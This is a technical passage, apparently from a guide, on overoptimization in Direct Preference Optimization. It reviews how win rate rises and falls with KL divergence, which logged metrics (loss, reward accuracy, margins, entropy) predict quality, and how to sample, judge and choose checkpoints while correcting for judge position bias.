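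Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately and had much lower win rates than the other two, despite its higher KL. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to decline. These results do not necessarily conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, because they held the reward model fixed while they changed the policy. In DPO the policy also acts as its own reward model, so a smaller policy has a weaker reward model, and smaller reward models did lead to lower gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

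The loss also mattered. DPO and SLiC behaved alike, while IPO reached lower KL at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization, showing little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. SLiC's loss also stops rewarding margins above 1, so limiting the reward for larger margins does not seem to be enough to reduce overoptimization. IPO may do better because it is the only one of the three that pulls the margin back towards a fixed value.

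Length is one possible cause of the decline, because DPO-trained models write longer and longer answers and judges may mark them down for it. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by adding a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the shape of the curve, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, and this pattern may have become worse. At low KL, the corrected model did worse than the standard one.

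They repeated part of the study with Gemma2-2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, using only DPO and SLiC. The trends were similar, so the hump is not limited to Pythia or summarisation.

### How well the formula fits, and how much the data can bear

Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's formula for reinforcement learning to their own results, with win rate in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, which is the form of Gao's formula for best-of-n, did about as well, so the DPO data do not favour either of Gao's formulas over the other. The comparison does support using √KL rather than KL as the axis. Rafailov and colleagues report no equivalent of the test at n = 60,000, in which a formula predicted results at divergences not yet measured.

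The paper reports one training run per configuration and gives no error bars, citing the cost of training. With 256 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error from sampling alone is about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points between neighbouring checkpoints could easily be chance. The evidence that the hump exists is stronger than the evidence for its position, because the pattern recurs across losses, model sizes and two datasets. All of the models are small by current standards, and the paper lists larger scales as future work.

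### Whether KL alone determines quality

An evaluator could infer a policy's quality from its KL if every policy lay on a single curve, as Gao and colleagues' runs with different penalties did. The results for Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a penalty on sampled KL to the DPO loss, seem at first to rule this out. Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR for one epoch with three random seeds, and the ± figures are standard deviations across those seeds.

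| Model | Method | KL in nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 44.90 ± 1.29 | 42.2% ± 2.5 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 27.07 ± 2.34 | 46.4% ± 2.4 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 68.95 ± 3.08 | 44.4% ± 0.4 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 48.98 ± 4.23 | 50.5% ± 1.9 |

HyPO had a higher win rate and a lower KL than DPO at both model sizes, although at 1.4 billion parameters the gain in win rate is only about twice its standard error. But both methods could lie on the same hump-shaped curve of win rate against KL. If the DPO runs had gone past the peak, a penalty that held the policy at 49 nats instead of 69 would leave it nearer the top. An earlier DPO checkpoint with a KL of 49 nats would show whether this happened. If it also won 50.5% of its comparisons, the penalty would have had the same effect as early stopping. The table only has results from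 the end of training, so it doesn't show whether HyPO has a higher win rate than DPO at the same KL.

A similar KL does not imply a similar win rate across different models. The smaller DPO model and the larger HyPO model had KLs of 45 and 49 nats, but their win rates were 8 points apart.

A proper test of the single-curve idea would compare policies of the same size at the same KL. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) come closer to this in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. During training, their method, ε-DPO, estimates whether a slightly higher or lower β would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly, and adjusts β for each preference pair accordingly. They trained Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's dialogues at β = 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and plotted KL against win rate over the dataset's chosen responses, using the PairRM model as the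 judge.

On that plot, ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than ordinary DPO. TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, moved further from the reference than either and could not match ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL. So two policies that start from the same model and have the same KL can differ in quality. Each curve uses only four values of β, which is enough to show a consistent ordering but not the exact size of the differences. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* found a similar gap on the IMDb task, where both versions of its method got higher reward than DPO while keeping the sequential KL low.

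Theory suggests that such gaps should be common, because a policy can win most comparisons with the reference model at very little KL. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the highest win rate possible at a given KL and finds that best-of-n nearly achieves it. The optimal policy adjusts the probability of each response according to its rank among the reference's responses. It wins 95% of comparisons at a KL of about 2.0 nats, and 99% at about 3.6. Best-of-19 also wins 95% at about 2.0 nats, since the best of 19 responses beats a fresh one 19 times out of 20.

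These figures assume a judge that ranks responses consistently and a policy that follows that ranking exactly, which no DPO run does. Still, a run at 45 or 69 nats has moved many times further than a high win rate requires. Most of its divergence must come from changes that the judge does not reward or that are not needed for the win rate. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, which used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain. They point out that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised a policy.

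The measured change in quality at a given KL also depends on the benchmark. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback, updating only the last four layers, and tested it on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 26.0% to 28.4%, while its average score on MT-Bench fell from 8.10 to 7.75.

### Larger models and newer data

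*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports the same decline in a larger model, but over training epochs rather than KL. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for up to four epochs and used GPT-4 to judge it against the model before training. DPO's win rate fell well below 50% in the second epoch, so the policy had become worse than the model it started from. Their own method, SquaredPO, avoided this drop.

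The paper reports these win rates by epoch, not by KL. Since KL tends to keep rising during DPO training, a fall in win rate over later epochs is good evidence that win rate also falls as KL increases. But epochs do not show how many nats a policy had moved when its win rate peaked, or whether two models peaked at the same KL.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work as evidence of the same problem and proposes a remedy, PEPO. PEPO trains several policies on separate parts of the data and gives a response high probability only if all of them do. They report that it improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and for Yi-34B, which is about five times the size of the largest Pythia model in the 2024 study. That improvement does not by itself show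 that quality had peaked and then fallen when those models were trained with DPO.

The timing of any peak also seems to vary. In the Pythia runs, win rate peaked at 25% of an epoch. Lee and colleagues followed Llama-3-8B-Instruct through one epoch of ε-DPO, with a checkpoint every fifth of an epoch, and describe both the divergence and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate as increasing. A quarter of an epoch is therefore not a general rule for when to stop. The model, data, judge and training method all differ between the two experiments, so the comparison does not show which of these explains the difference in timing.

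*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) offers an explanation of why loosely constrained runs decline. Near the start of training, the DPO loss behaves like a preference term plus a penalty on the squared difference between the two log-ratios. If the responses come from the current policy, this penalty pushes in the same direction as a reverse KL penalty. But DPO trains on a fixed dataset of responses, so the two penalties match less well as the policy moves away from the reference model.

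They illustrate this with four possible responses. At high β the two penalties push in nearly the same direction, but as β shrinks they quickly diverge and can even push in opposite directions. The restraint is therefore weakest in the runs that drift furthest. Their method gives more weight to pairs whose responses the current policy is likely to write, and caps the weights to limit their variance. They report that it reduces overoptimization most when regularisation is weak. They also cite a 2024 comparison by Tang and colleagues, in which methods that sample from the current policy also overoptimized but lost less quality than offline methods as KL grew.

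More preference data should move the peak to a higher KL, though perhaps not by much. In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, the largest possible gain grows with the square root of either the KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats of useful divergence. The TL;DR dataset has 92,000 comparisons, which would limit useful divergence to about 12 nats even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt.

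Experiments testing the formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, the experiments used best-of-n and a related way of reweighting responses, not DPO. The theory also treats each response's reward as independent of all the others, whereas a language model can generalise from one response to similar ones. So 12 nats is not a ceiling for a DPO run, but the slow growth is a reason not to expect a much larger dataset to justify a much larger KL.

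### Which KL values are comparable

KL comparisons are safest between checkpoints of one run, measured on the same prompts with the same sampling settings. Comparisons between runs that differ only in β are the next safest. Rafailov and colleagues put such runs on one curve for each loss and model size, and the formula fitted them reasonably well.

Curves of win rate against KL are not comparable across training methods, as the results for ε-DPO and best-of-n show, or across model sizes. KL is measured from the reference model, so two policies can each be 20 nats from different references and have little in common. Even with the same method and model, different settings can produce very different distances. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback at two values of β, with the learning rate scaled to compensate. From the first epoch on, the validation losses differed by at most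 0.005, but one run's KL per token was about three to four times the other's. In a similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3, the ratio reached about ten by the sixth epoch.

Comparing figures from different papers takes even more care. Song and colleagues capped summaries at 53 tokens, while the overoptimization study allowed 512, and longer responses usually have a larger KL. The names of the two KL directions also vary, with Kruzhilov using "forward" for KL(π_θ‖π_ref), which Song and colleagues call reverse KL. The number of nats at which a published curve peaks can therefore serve as a target for another run only if the dataset, model, method and way of measuring KL all match.

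## Whether rewards, margins and log-probabilities predict win rate

Measuring win rate or sampled KL requires generating responses, so a metric in the training log that showed when win rate had peaked would save a lot of work. Researchers have compared most of the logged metrics with win rate or a close substitute.

Choosing a checkpoint within a run is a different problem from comparing runs with different settings. A metric that rises throughout training cannot show where win rate peaks within a run, but it could still rank the finished models from several runs.

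### Loss and reward accuracy

In their study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues plotted loss and reward accuracy against GPT-4 win rates for their Pythia models. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs whose chosen response has the higher implicit reward. For DPO and SLiC, they found little or no correlation between reward accuracy and win rate. For IPO, they found a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the preferences better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, accuracy had no discernible relation to win rate. Loss predicted win rate no better, although a lower loss usually accompanies a better model in pretraining and instruction tuning.

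Noise may have hidden a weak relation. Each evaluation used 256 held-out prompts, so the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points at an accuracy of 70%, and the win rates are about as noisy. If models of one size differed by only a few points in accuracy, this much noise could hide even a moderate correlation. The runs also used seven values of β, so their losses are not directly comparable.

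Overoptimization would also weaken the correlation. Suppose five successive checkpoints have reward accuracies of 62%, 64%, 66%, 68% and 70%, and win rates of 40%, 50%, 54%, 50% and 40%. The correlation is +0.97 over the first three checkpoints, −0.97 over the last three and zero over all five. Accuracy keeps rising after win rate peaks at the third checkpoint, so accuracy alone can't identify that checkpoint as the best.

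Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward can fit the preference data well while the policy performs badly. They interpret a policy's logits as estimates of the value of each possible next token, including tokens that never appear at that point in the data. If some of those estimates are too high, the policy generates the overvalued tokens, but the loss and accuracy on the dataset's responses may not change.

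### A worked case in which the lower loss goes with the lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that a lower DPO loss does not always mean a higher win rate, partly because the loss covers only the pairs in the dataset. But they show that the mismatch remains even if one response in every pair comes from the current policy, the other comes from the reference, and the exact preference probabilities are known.

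One of the paper's examples has three possible responses. Raters prefer y1 to y2 90% of the time, y2 to y3 60% of the time, and y1 to y3 93% of the time. With β = 1, two policies compare as follows:

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of y1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Probability of y2 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Probability of y3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
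| Win rate against the reference | 50% | 69% | 71% |
| KL from the reference, in nats | 0 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Policy A has the lower loss, but policy B has a higher win rate and is slightly closer to the reference. So A's lower loss does not reflect a better trade-off between quality and divergence.

The policies differ mainly in how they treat y2 and y3. Against the reference's responses, y2 wins 50% of the time and y3 wins 41%, so policy B raises its win rate by writing y2 where policy A writes y3. But the loss also depends on how confidently the implicit rewards predict raters' choices. Policy B's implicit rewards give a 97% probability that raters will prefer y2 to y3, when the true figure is 60%. Policy A's give 15%, which wrongly favours y3. Policy B still has the higher average loss on these pairs, 1.44 against 1.22, because its implicit rewards are overconfident. That overconfidence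 doesn't affect the quality of its responses.

In ordinary DPO, both responses in a pair may come from the reference. The same arithmetic then gives losses of 0.84 for policy A and 0.93 for policy B. Both are higher than the untrained model's loss of 0.69, even though each policy beats the reference about 70% of the time.

Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by something other than the loss. They argue that only a form of win rate can properly evaluate a policy from preference data alone. They require an evaluation to weight each response by how often the policy generates it, which loss and accuracy on a fixed dataset do not do.

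They found that the loss was more informative in methods that optimise an estimate of win rate directly. They trained Pythia 2.8B with PPO in 72 settings, varying the dataset, objective, β and source of preference estimates. Lower training loss went with higher win rate on test prompts, with a p-value of about 0.00008 in a rank correlation test. This relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value does not measure how accurately the loss predicts win rate.

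### Ranking accuracy near the reference and far from it

Reward accuracy compares the policy with the reference. Ranking accuracy is a simpler measure that uses only the policy. It is the share of pairs for which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice because users receive samples from the policy alone.

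Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy can disagree. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 nats higher than the chosen one, and DPO narrows this gap to 5 nats. The chosen log-ratio is then 15 nats above the rejected one, which at β = 0.1 gives a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20. The pair is correct under reward accuracy because the margin is positive. But the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, so the pair is wrong under ranking accuracy.

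Chen and colleagues derive the loss at which the ranking becomes correct. If the reference favours the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.127 for c = 20 and to 0.0067 for c = 50. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) makes the same point by treating DPO as a smooth version of a margin-ranking loss. When the reference favours the rejected response, the target margin is negative, so a policy can reach a low loss while still preferring that response.

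In practice DPO corrects few of the reference's ranking mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and followed 1,000 training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference had ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy therefore mostly reflects the reference. Four widely used models, Zephyr-7B-DPO, Tülu-2-DPO-7B, Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, had ranking accuracies of only 40% to 42% on the AlpacaFarm validation set. Length partly explains these low scores, because chosen responses are usually longer and longer responses have lower probabilities. When Chen and colleagues divided log-probabilities by length, the scores rose to 53% or 54%.

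They then tested whether ranking accuracy follows win rate during training. At successive checkpoints in one epoch of DPO, they generated 500 responses to training prompts and had GPT-4 judge them. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the policy moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that point, so waiting for it to rise would have meant stopping training too late.

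A second experiment multiplied the reference's part of the DPO loss by a factor γ, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. A larger γ gives the reference more influence. Ranking accuracy and win rate agreed better at larger values of γ, which supports the idea that their relation depends on the model's distance from the reference.

These experiments do not give a distance at which to stop relying on ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured distance by how far the model's weights had moved, which has no fixed conversion to nats. They also used a single dataset and measured win rate on training prompts. Reward accuracy probably behaves like ranking accuracy within a run, because both depend on the same difference between log-ratios. A pair counts as correct for reward accuracy when that difference exceeds zero, and for ranking accuracy when it exceeds c.

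### The chosen log-probability

Rafailov and colleagues had more success predicting win rate from the chosen reward. They plotted win rate against the square root of the forward KL, which they estimated from held-out chosen log-ratios. Win rate rose and then fell as this KL grew, much as it did with sampled KL. They conclude that the likelihood of the chosen responses must fall somewhat for the model to improve, but that too large a fall accompanies worse summaries.

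A falling chosen log-ratio can therefore occur on either side of the peak. If it goes from −12 to −20 nats between two checkpoints, win rate may have risen or fallen. But the chosen log-ratio may be a usable substitute for distance when sampling takes too much compute, because its plot had a similar shape to the one for sampled KL. This requires a reference fine-tuned on similar responses, as the paper's was. In a run where the chosen log-ratio is positive, the forward KL estimate is negative and has no real square root to plot.

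Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in larger models. They trained 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R on UltraFeedback and a proprietary set of more than 100,000 preference pairs. The losses were DPO, IPO and a hinge loss related to SLiC, each with six settings of its main hyperparameter. They recorded the average log-probability per token of the chosen responses in a validation set, without subtracting the reference model's value.

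A reward model's scores, rather than a judge's verdicts, measured quality. The policy and a comparator such as GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 433 prompts, and the logistic function σ converted the difference between their scores into a win probability. A higher chosen log-probability did not reliably go with a higher win probability. A quadratic curve fitted the relation better than a straight line, reducing the typical error by 24% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger. Some improvement would occur by chance because a quadratic has an extra parameter, but the best results often had log-probabilities in the middle of the range.

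Within one run, whole-response log-probabilities on fixed pairs rise and fall with the log-ratios, but Shi and colleagues' per-token average can behave a little differently because it gives more weight to tokens in short responses. Raw log-probabilities also differ between models with different references for reasons unrelated to DPO.

The best log-probability for chosen responses depends on what the evaluator wants from the model. Shi and colleagues found that models with lower values produced more varied text, which they link to better performance on unfamiliar prompts. Models with higher values did better on the factual questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA. A checkpoint selected for its win rate on open-ended prompts may therefore have lost some accuracy on factual ones.

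Shi and colleagues also tried combining DPO with a supervised loss on the chosen responses. The added loss had little effect on win probability when it barely changed the log-probability of those responses, and raising that log-probability too far could still reduce performance. They regard the loss as a way to control the log-probability, but not as a guarantee of better results.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports that, in tests of 16 DPO configurations, whether the chosen reward was positive was more informative than margin or accuracy for selecting a checkpoint. The configurations varied β, the learning rate and the number of steps, and were tested on tau2-bench, a benchmark whose tasks include airline, retail and banking services. One configuration improved scores in all three areas. Another dropped the banking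 score to 0.01, and a third made the model forget how to handle airline and retail tasks.

This does not necessarily conflict with the summarisation results. In the tool-calling experiment, the chosen response was a correct one, and there may have been few other ways to complete the task. A policy that made it less likely than the reference did was losing a skill. A Reddit post has many good summaries, so a policy can make the dataset's summary less likely while writing better ones. Tau2-bench also measures task performance, not win rate, and some of the failures were severe. Requiring a positive chosen reward might help rule out damaged checkpoints without showing which of the sound ones is best.

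An earlier model in the tool-calling study was trained without a prompt that it later received in deployment, and it lowered the online reward from 0.349 to 0.296. The training log could not have shown this failure, because a trainer computes its metrics under the training prompt, and they provide no evidence about how the model behaves with a different one.

### The margin as a stopping signal

Shi and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether the margin can show when to stop training. They tracked win probability and the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities throughout training. The runs with the largest gaps did not perform best. For DPO and IPO, very large gaps tended to accompany falling win probability after 1,000 steps (about half an epoch of UltraFeedback at their batch size of 32). But they did not identify a gap at which to stop, or compare models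 stopped at a preset gap with models chosen by win probability.

Shi and colleagues compared win probability with the chosen and rejected log-probabilities of checkpoints saved every 50 steps. The highest win probability did not occur at the most extreme combination of high chosen and low rejected log-probability. Requiring a high chosen log-probability alongside a large margin is therefore not enough to make the margin a reliable measure of quality.

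Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, deliberately gave up some separation between the two responses to keep chosen responses likelier. Their loss multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ( β · chosen log-ratio − f · β · rejected log-ratio )

At f = 0.75, lowering the rejected log-ratio by 4 nats reduces the loss as much as raising the chosen log-ratio by 3 nats. Training therefore pushes the rejected response's probability down less strongly.

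This helps with the pairs most prone to likelihood displacement, whose chosen and rejected responses are similar. Yang and colleagues prove that, after a single step from the same starting point, the difference in chosen log-probability between their method and DPO is proportional to 1 − f. Its sign depends on whether the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities point in similar directions. With a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the UltraFeedback test set, the gradients pointed in similar directions for 71% of pairs. A similar calculation for a smoothed version of reward accuracy predicted a decrease for 82% of pairs. They recommend keeping f close to 1 to raise the chosen probability without reducing accuracy much.

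The DPO-Shift paper reports experiments on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B that show the predicted trade-off between a higher chosen log-probability and a smaller reward margin. It also reports that DPO-Shift could outperform DPO on MT-Bench and did so consistently in a win-rate experiment. A method can therefore do better despite separating the dataset's pairs less well, which is a good reason not to rank methods by margin or reward accuracy. But these experiments compare models trained with different losses, so they do not establish that, within an ordinary DPO run, a checkpoint with a smaller margin or a higher chosen log-probability will have a higher win rate.

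The dataset can also limit these metrics. Yang and colleagues found an UltraFeedback pair in which the chosen and rejected responses were both "Female." Every policy has a margin of zero on such a pair, so it always counts as wrong under a strict reward accuracy test. Averages depend partly on how many near-identical pairs the dataset contains, so a margin or accuracy that looks low on one dataset may be normal on another.

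### Entropy and probability mass as warning signs

The chosen log-probability can fall while the policy improves, so Shi and colleagues looked for signs that it had fallen too far. They propose two signs, both calculated from the ten most likely next tokens. One is the entropy of the distribution over those tokens, which is high when their probabilities are similar. The other is the tokens' combined probability.

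Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose at first and later fell. Shi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the probabilities of tokens in the chosen responses. If the token from the chosen response has a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative has the rest, the entropy is 0.72 bits. As training lowers the chosen token's probability to 0.5, entropy rises to 1 bit. If the probability falls further to 0.2, entropy returns to 0.72 bits, but the alternative is now the more likely token. Shi and colleagues found that win probability often peaked when entropy did.

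Shi and colleagues suggest stopping a run when entropy falls below a threshold. In the example, entropy is the same at a probability of 0.2 as at 0.8, so a threshold could stop the run before it had improved at all. The change from rising to falling entropy is a more useful sign. It also doesn't depend on the units of entropy, which are unclear in the paper. Shi and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which give ten equally likely tokens an entropy of 3.3 bits, but elsewhere they describe the maximum as 1.

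With the hinge loss, by contrast, entropy kept rising while the ten tokens' combined probability fell. The policy was then more likely to pick unusual tokens, which can produce confused text or sudden switches between languages. An evaluator who watched only entropy would have missed the fall in probability. The entropy that TRL logs is not a direct substitute for Shi and colleagues' measure because it covers the whole vocabulary. It can rise when probability moves from the ten leading tokens to many unlikely ones, even if entropy among the ten is falling.

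Shi and colleagues call these indicators reliable, but their evidence is mainly that the curves change direction at similar times. They did not choose a stopping rule on some runs and test it on others. Their quality scores also came from a single reward model, on text sampled at temperature 0.5. For now, it is better to measure win rate when entropy reverses than to stop training on that basis alone.

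### What each signal can support

In the table below, the loss, accuracies, margin and log-probabilities are computed on a fixed set of held-out pairs. "Across runs" means comparing runs that have the same reference model and data but differ in settings such as β or the learning rate.

| Signal | What it estimates | Evidence on win rate | Safe use within a run | Safe use across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
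| DPO loss | How well the implicit rewards predict the preference labels | Little or no relation; can keep falling after win rate has peaked | Detecting failed training or overfitting to the pairs | None for ranking quality, especially when β differs |
| Reward accuracy | Share of pairs on which the policy has shifted towards the chosen response relative to the rejected one | Little or no relation among models of one size | Checking that the policy is learning the labels | Finding runs that learned almost nothing |
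| Ranking accuracy | Share of pairs on which the policy itself favours the chosen response | Rises with win rate near the reference, then continues to rise as win rate falls | Following early progress | None for ranking quality |
| Implicit reward margin | Separation between chosen and rejected responses, in β × nats | The largest gaps do not give the best results and can accompany a decline | Checking that training still separates the pairs | Comparing separation after dividing by β, but not quality |
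| Chosen reward divided by β | Minus the forward KL, if the chosen responses resemble the reference's own | Win rate rises, then falls, as this value becomes more negative | Tracking approximate distance between KL measurements | Ordering runs by approximate distance, after checking a few against sampled KL |
| Chosen log-probability | The same movement, plus a constant set by the reference | Win probability from a reward model is often best in the middle of the range | The same as for the chosen reward | The same, if the reference and the pairs are identical |
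| Top-10 entropy | How evenly the policy spreads probability among the leading tokens | Under DPO and IPO, often turns when win probability peaks | Deciding when to measure win rate | None for comparing levels |
| Top-10 probability mass | How much probability remains on the leading tokens | Fell as quality declined under a hinge loss | Deciding when to read samples for confused text | Finding runs whose samples need checking |

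## Placing your own checkpoints on the curve and choosing one

The training log can help an evaluator decide when to measure, but choosing a checkpoint requires a KL and a win rate for each candidate. A few hundred responses usually give a good enough KL estimate. Win rate estimates are much noisier, which limits how precisely anyone can locate the peak.

### When to save, sample and judge

Checkpoints should be closest together early in the run, because win rate can peak within the first quarter of an epoch. One workable schedule is to save the policy every 2.5% of the epoch up to 25%, then every 12.5%, which makes 16 checkpoints. In an epoch of 720 steps, that means saving every 18 steps at first and every 90 steps later.

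1. Before training, set aside several hundred preference pairs, a set of prompts for choosing the checkpoint, and a separate set of prompts for the final test.
2. At every save, compute the loss, rewards and log-probabilities on the held-out pairs.
3. Generate one response to each selection prompt from every saved checkpoint, at temperature 1, and score it under the policy and the reference to get the KL and the length.
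4. Send the same responses to the judge for the reference and for six to eight checkpoints spread evenly over √KL.
5. If win rate seems to turn between two of these checkpoints, judge the ones in between.

Using the same responses for every measurement saves generation and keeps the two axes consistent. Plotting a win rate measured on greedy text against a KL measured at temperature 1 would be misleading because they describe different distributions. If the deployed model will use a lower temperature, the evaluator can then test the few remaining candidates at that setting.

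The costs below are for an invented run with a 7-billion-parameter model, 60,000 training pairs, 500 held-out pairs, 256 selection prompts and responses of 300 tokens.

| Step | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Save the weights as 16-bit numbers | 14 gigabytes of disk space |
| Score the held-out pairs under the policy | 300,000 response tokens |
| Generate responses to the selection prompts | 77,000 tokens |
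| Score those responses under both models | 154,000 tokens |
| Measure their length | Nothing extra |
| Judge each response in both orders | 512 calls, or about 510,000 input tokens at 1,000 per call |

One epoch of training processes 36 million response tokens. Training on a token takes about four times as much computation as scoring one, because it needs a forward and a backward pass through the policy and a forward pass through the reference. Scoring and sampling all 16 checkpoints therefore adds about 6% to the computation, but more than that to the running time, because a model generates text one token at a time.

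The judge is cheap at this scale. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists GPT-5.4's April 2026 price as $2.50 per million input tokens, or about $1.30 per checkpoint before output tokens. With 2,500 prompts, that would rise to $12.50, and generation would also cost about ten times as much.

### One run over time and a sweep over β

An evaluator can get points at different KLs by measuring one run at several checkpoints, or by training several runs with different β and measuring each at the end. Rafailov and colleagues did both and fitted the same formula to the combined points. But points from the two methods don't necessarily lie on the same curve.

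Suppose a run at β = 0.05 passes a KL of 30 nats after a fifth of the epoch, and a run at β = 0.2 reaches it only at the end. The second policy has trained on five times as many pairs. A larger share of its gradient has also come from pairs it still got wrong, because at a higher β the loss on a pair flattens out at a smaller difference between the log-ratios. If the learning rate falls during the epoch, the second policy has been through the whole decay, while the first was saved when its updates were still large. Any of these differences could give the two policies different win rates at the same KL.

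It is safer to plot points from the run and points from the sweep with different markers and fit them separately. Where a point from the run and one from the sweep have nearly the same KL, comparing their win rates on the same prompts tests whether a single curve fits both. If the sweep's policy is clearly better at 30 nats, retraining with a higher β is more useful than stopping the first run early.

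### Choosing the comparator

Every checkpoint should be compared against the same saved responses, one per prompt, because generating new ones each time would add noise. These are usually the dataset's chosen responses or a set generated by the reference model.

A comparator close to the checkpoints in quality gives the most information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small improvement in quality raises a win rate of p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), while the standard error is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). Detecting the same small improvement therefore takes about 2.8 times as many prompts when a checkpoint wins 90% of its comparisons as when it wins 50%. Using the reference's own responses as the comparator gives the curve a known starting point, since the reference should score 50% against itself, but good checkpoints may end up near 80% or 90%. A somewhat stronger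 comparator keeps their win rates closer to 50%.

### Answer order and ties

Language models used as judges often favour a response because of its position. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that when three small judges compared answers in both orders, their verdicts were inconsistent on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also found this bias with long responses. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs.

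The standard remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. The checkpoint gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss in each order, and the prompt's score is the average of the two results. If the judge picks the first response both times, the checkpoint gets 0.5, as in a tie.

Two orders also reveal how biased the judge is. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2 (the first response is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). With v₁ as the verdict when the checkpoint's response comes first and v₂ as the verdict when it comes second,

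quality = (v₁ − v₂)/2 and position bias = (v₁ + v₂)/2

If the judge slightly prefers the checkpoint's response when it comes first (+1) and calls a tie when it comes second (0), both values are 0.5. Treating the five verdicts as evenly spaced is an approximation.

Judging both orders doubles the number of calls, and using the extra calls on new prompts might reduce the error more. Suppose the verdict follows position on 30% of prompts, and the checkpoint wins half of the rest. With 256 prompts, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points with one random order per prompt and 2.6 with both orders. Using the extra calls to judge another 256 prompts, in one random order each, lowers it to 2.2. So when more prompts and responses are easy to get, it can be enough to judge a subset in both orders to check the bias, and use one order for the rest. The evaluator should then draw the order once per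 prompt and keep it for every checkpoint, because a judge that goes by position on a prompt will then give every checkpoint the same verdict, and the effect cancels when they are compared.

Dropping ties makes checkpoints harder to compare. A checkpoint with 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties scores 55% if ties count as half, but 60% if the evaluator drops them. The 60% score uses only 50 of the prompts, and another checkpoint would tie on different prompts, so its score would use a different set.

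Judges most often reverse their verdicts when two responses are about equally good. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. A judge's overall reversal rate did not reliably predict how well it ranked the texts. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on 22% of pairs, yet its ranking agreed with the teachers' about as well as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78%.

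This is reassuring for anyone ranking very different models, but neighbouring checkpoints are often nearly equal. Brocai and Becker note that close pairs matter more when systems perform similarly. A judge asked to compare two neighbouring checkpoints directly may therefore produce mostly reversals and ties.

### Choosing the judge

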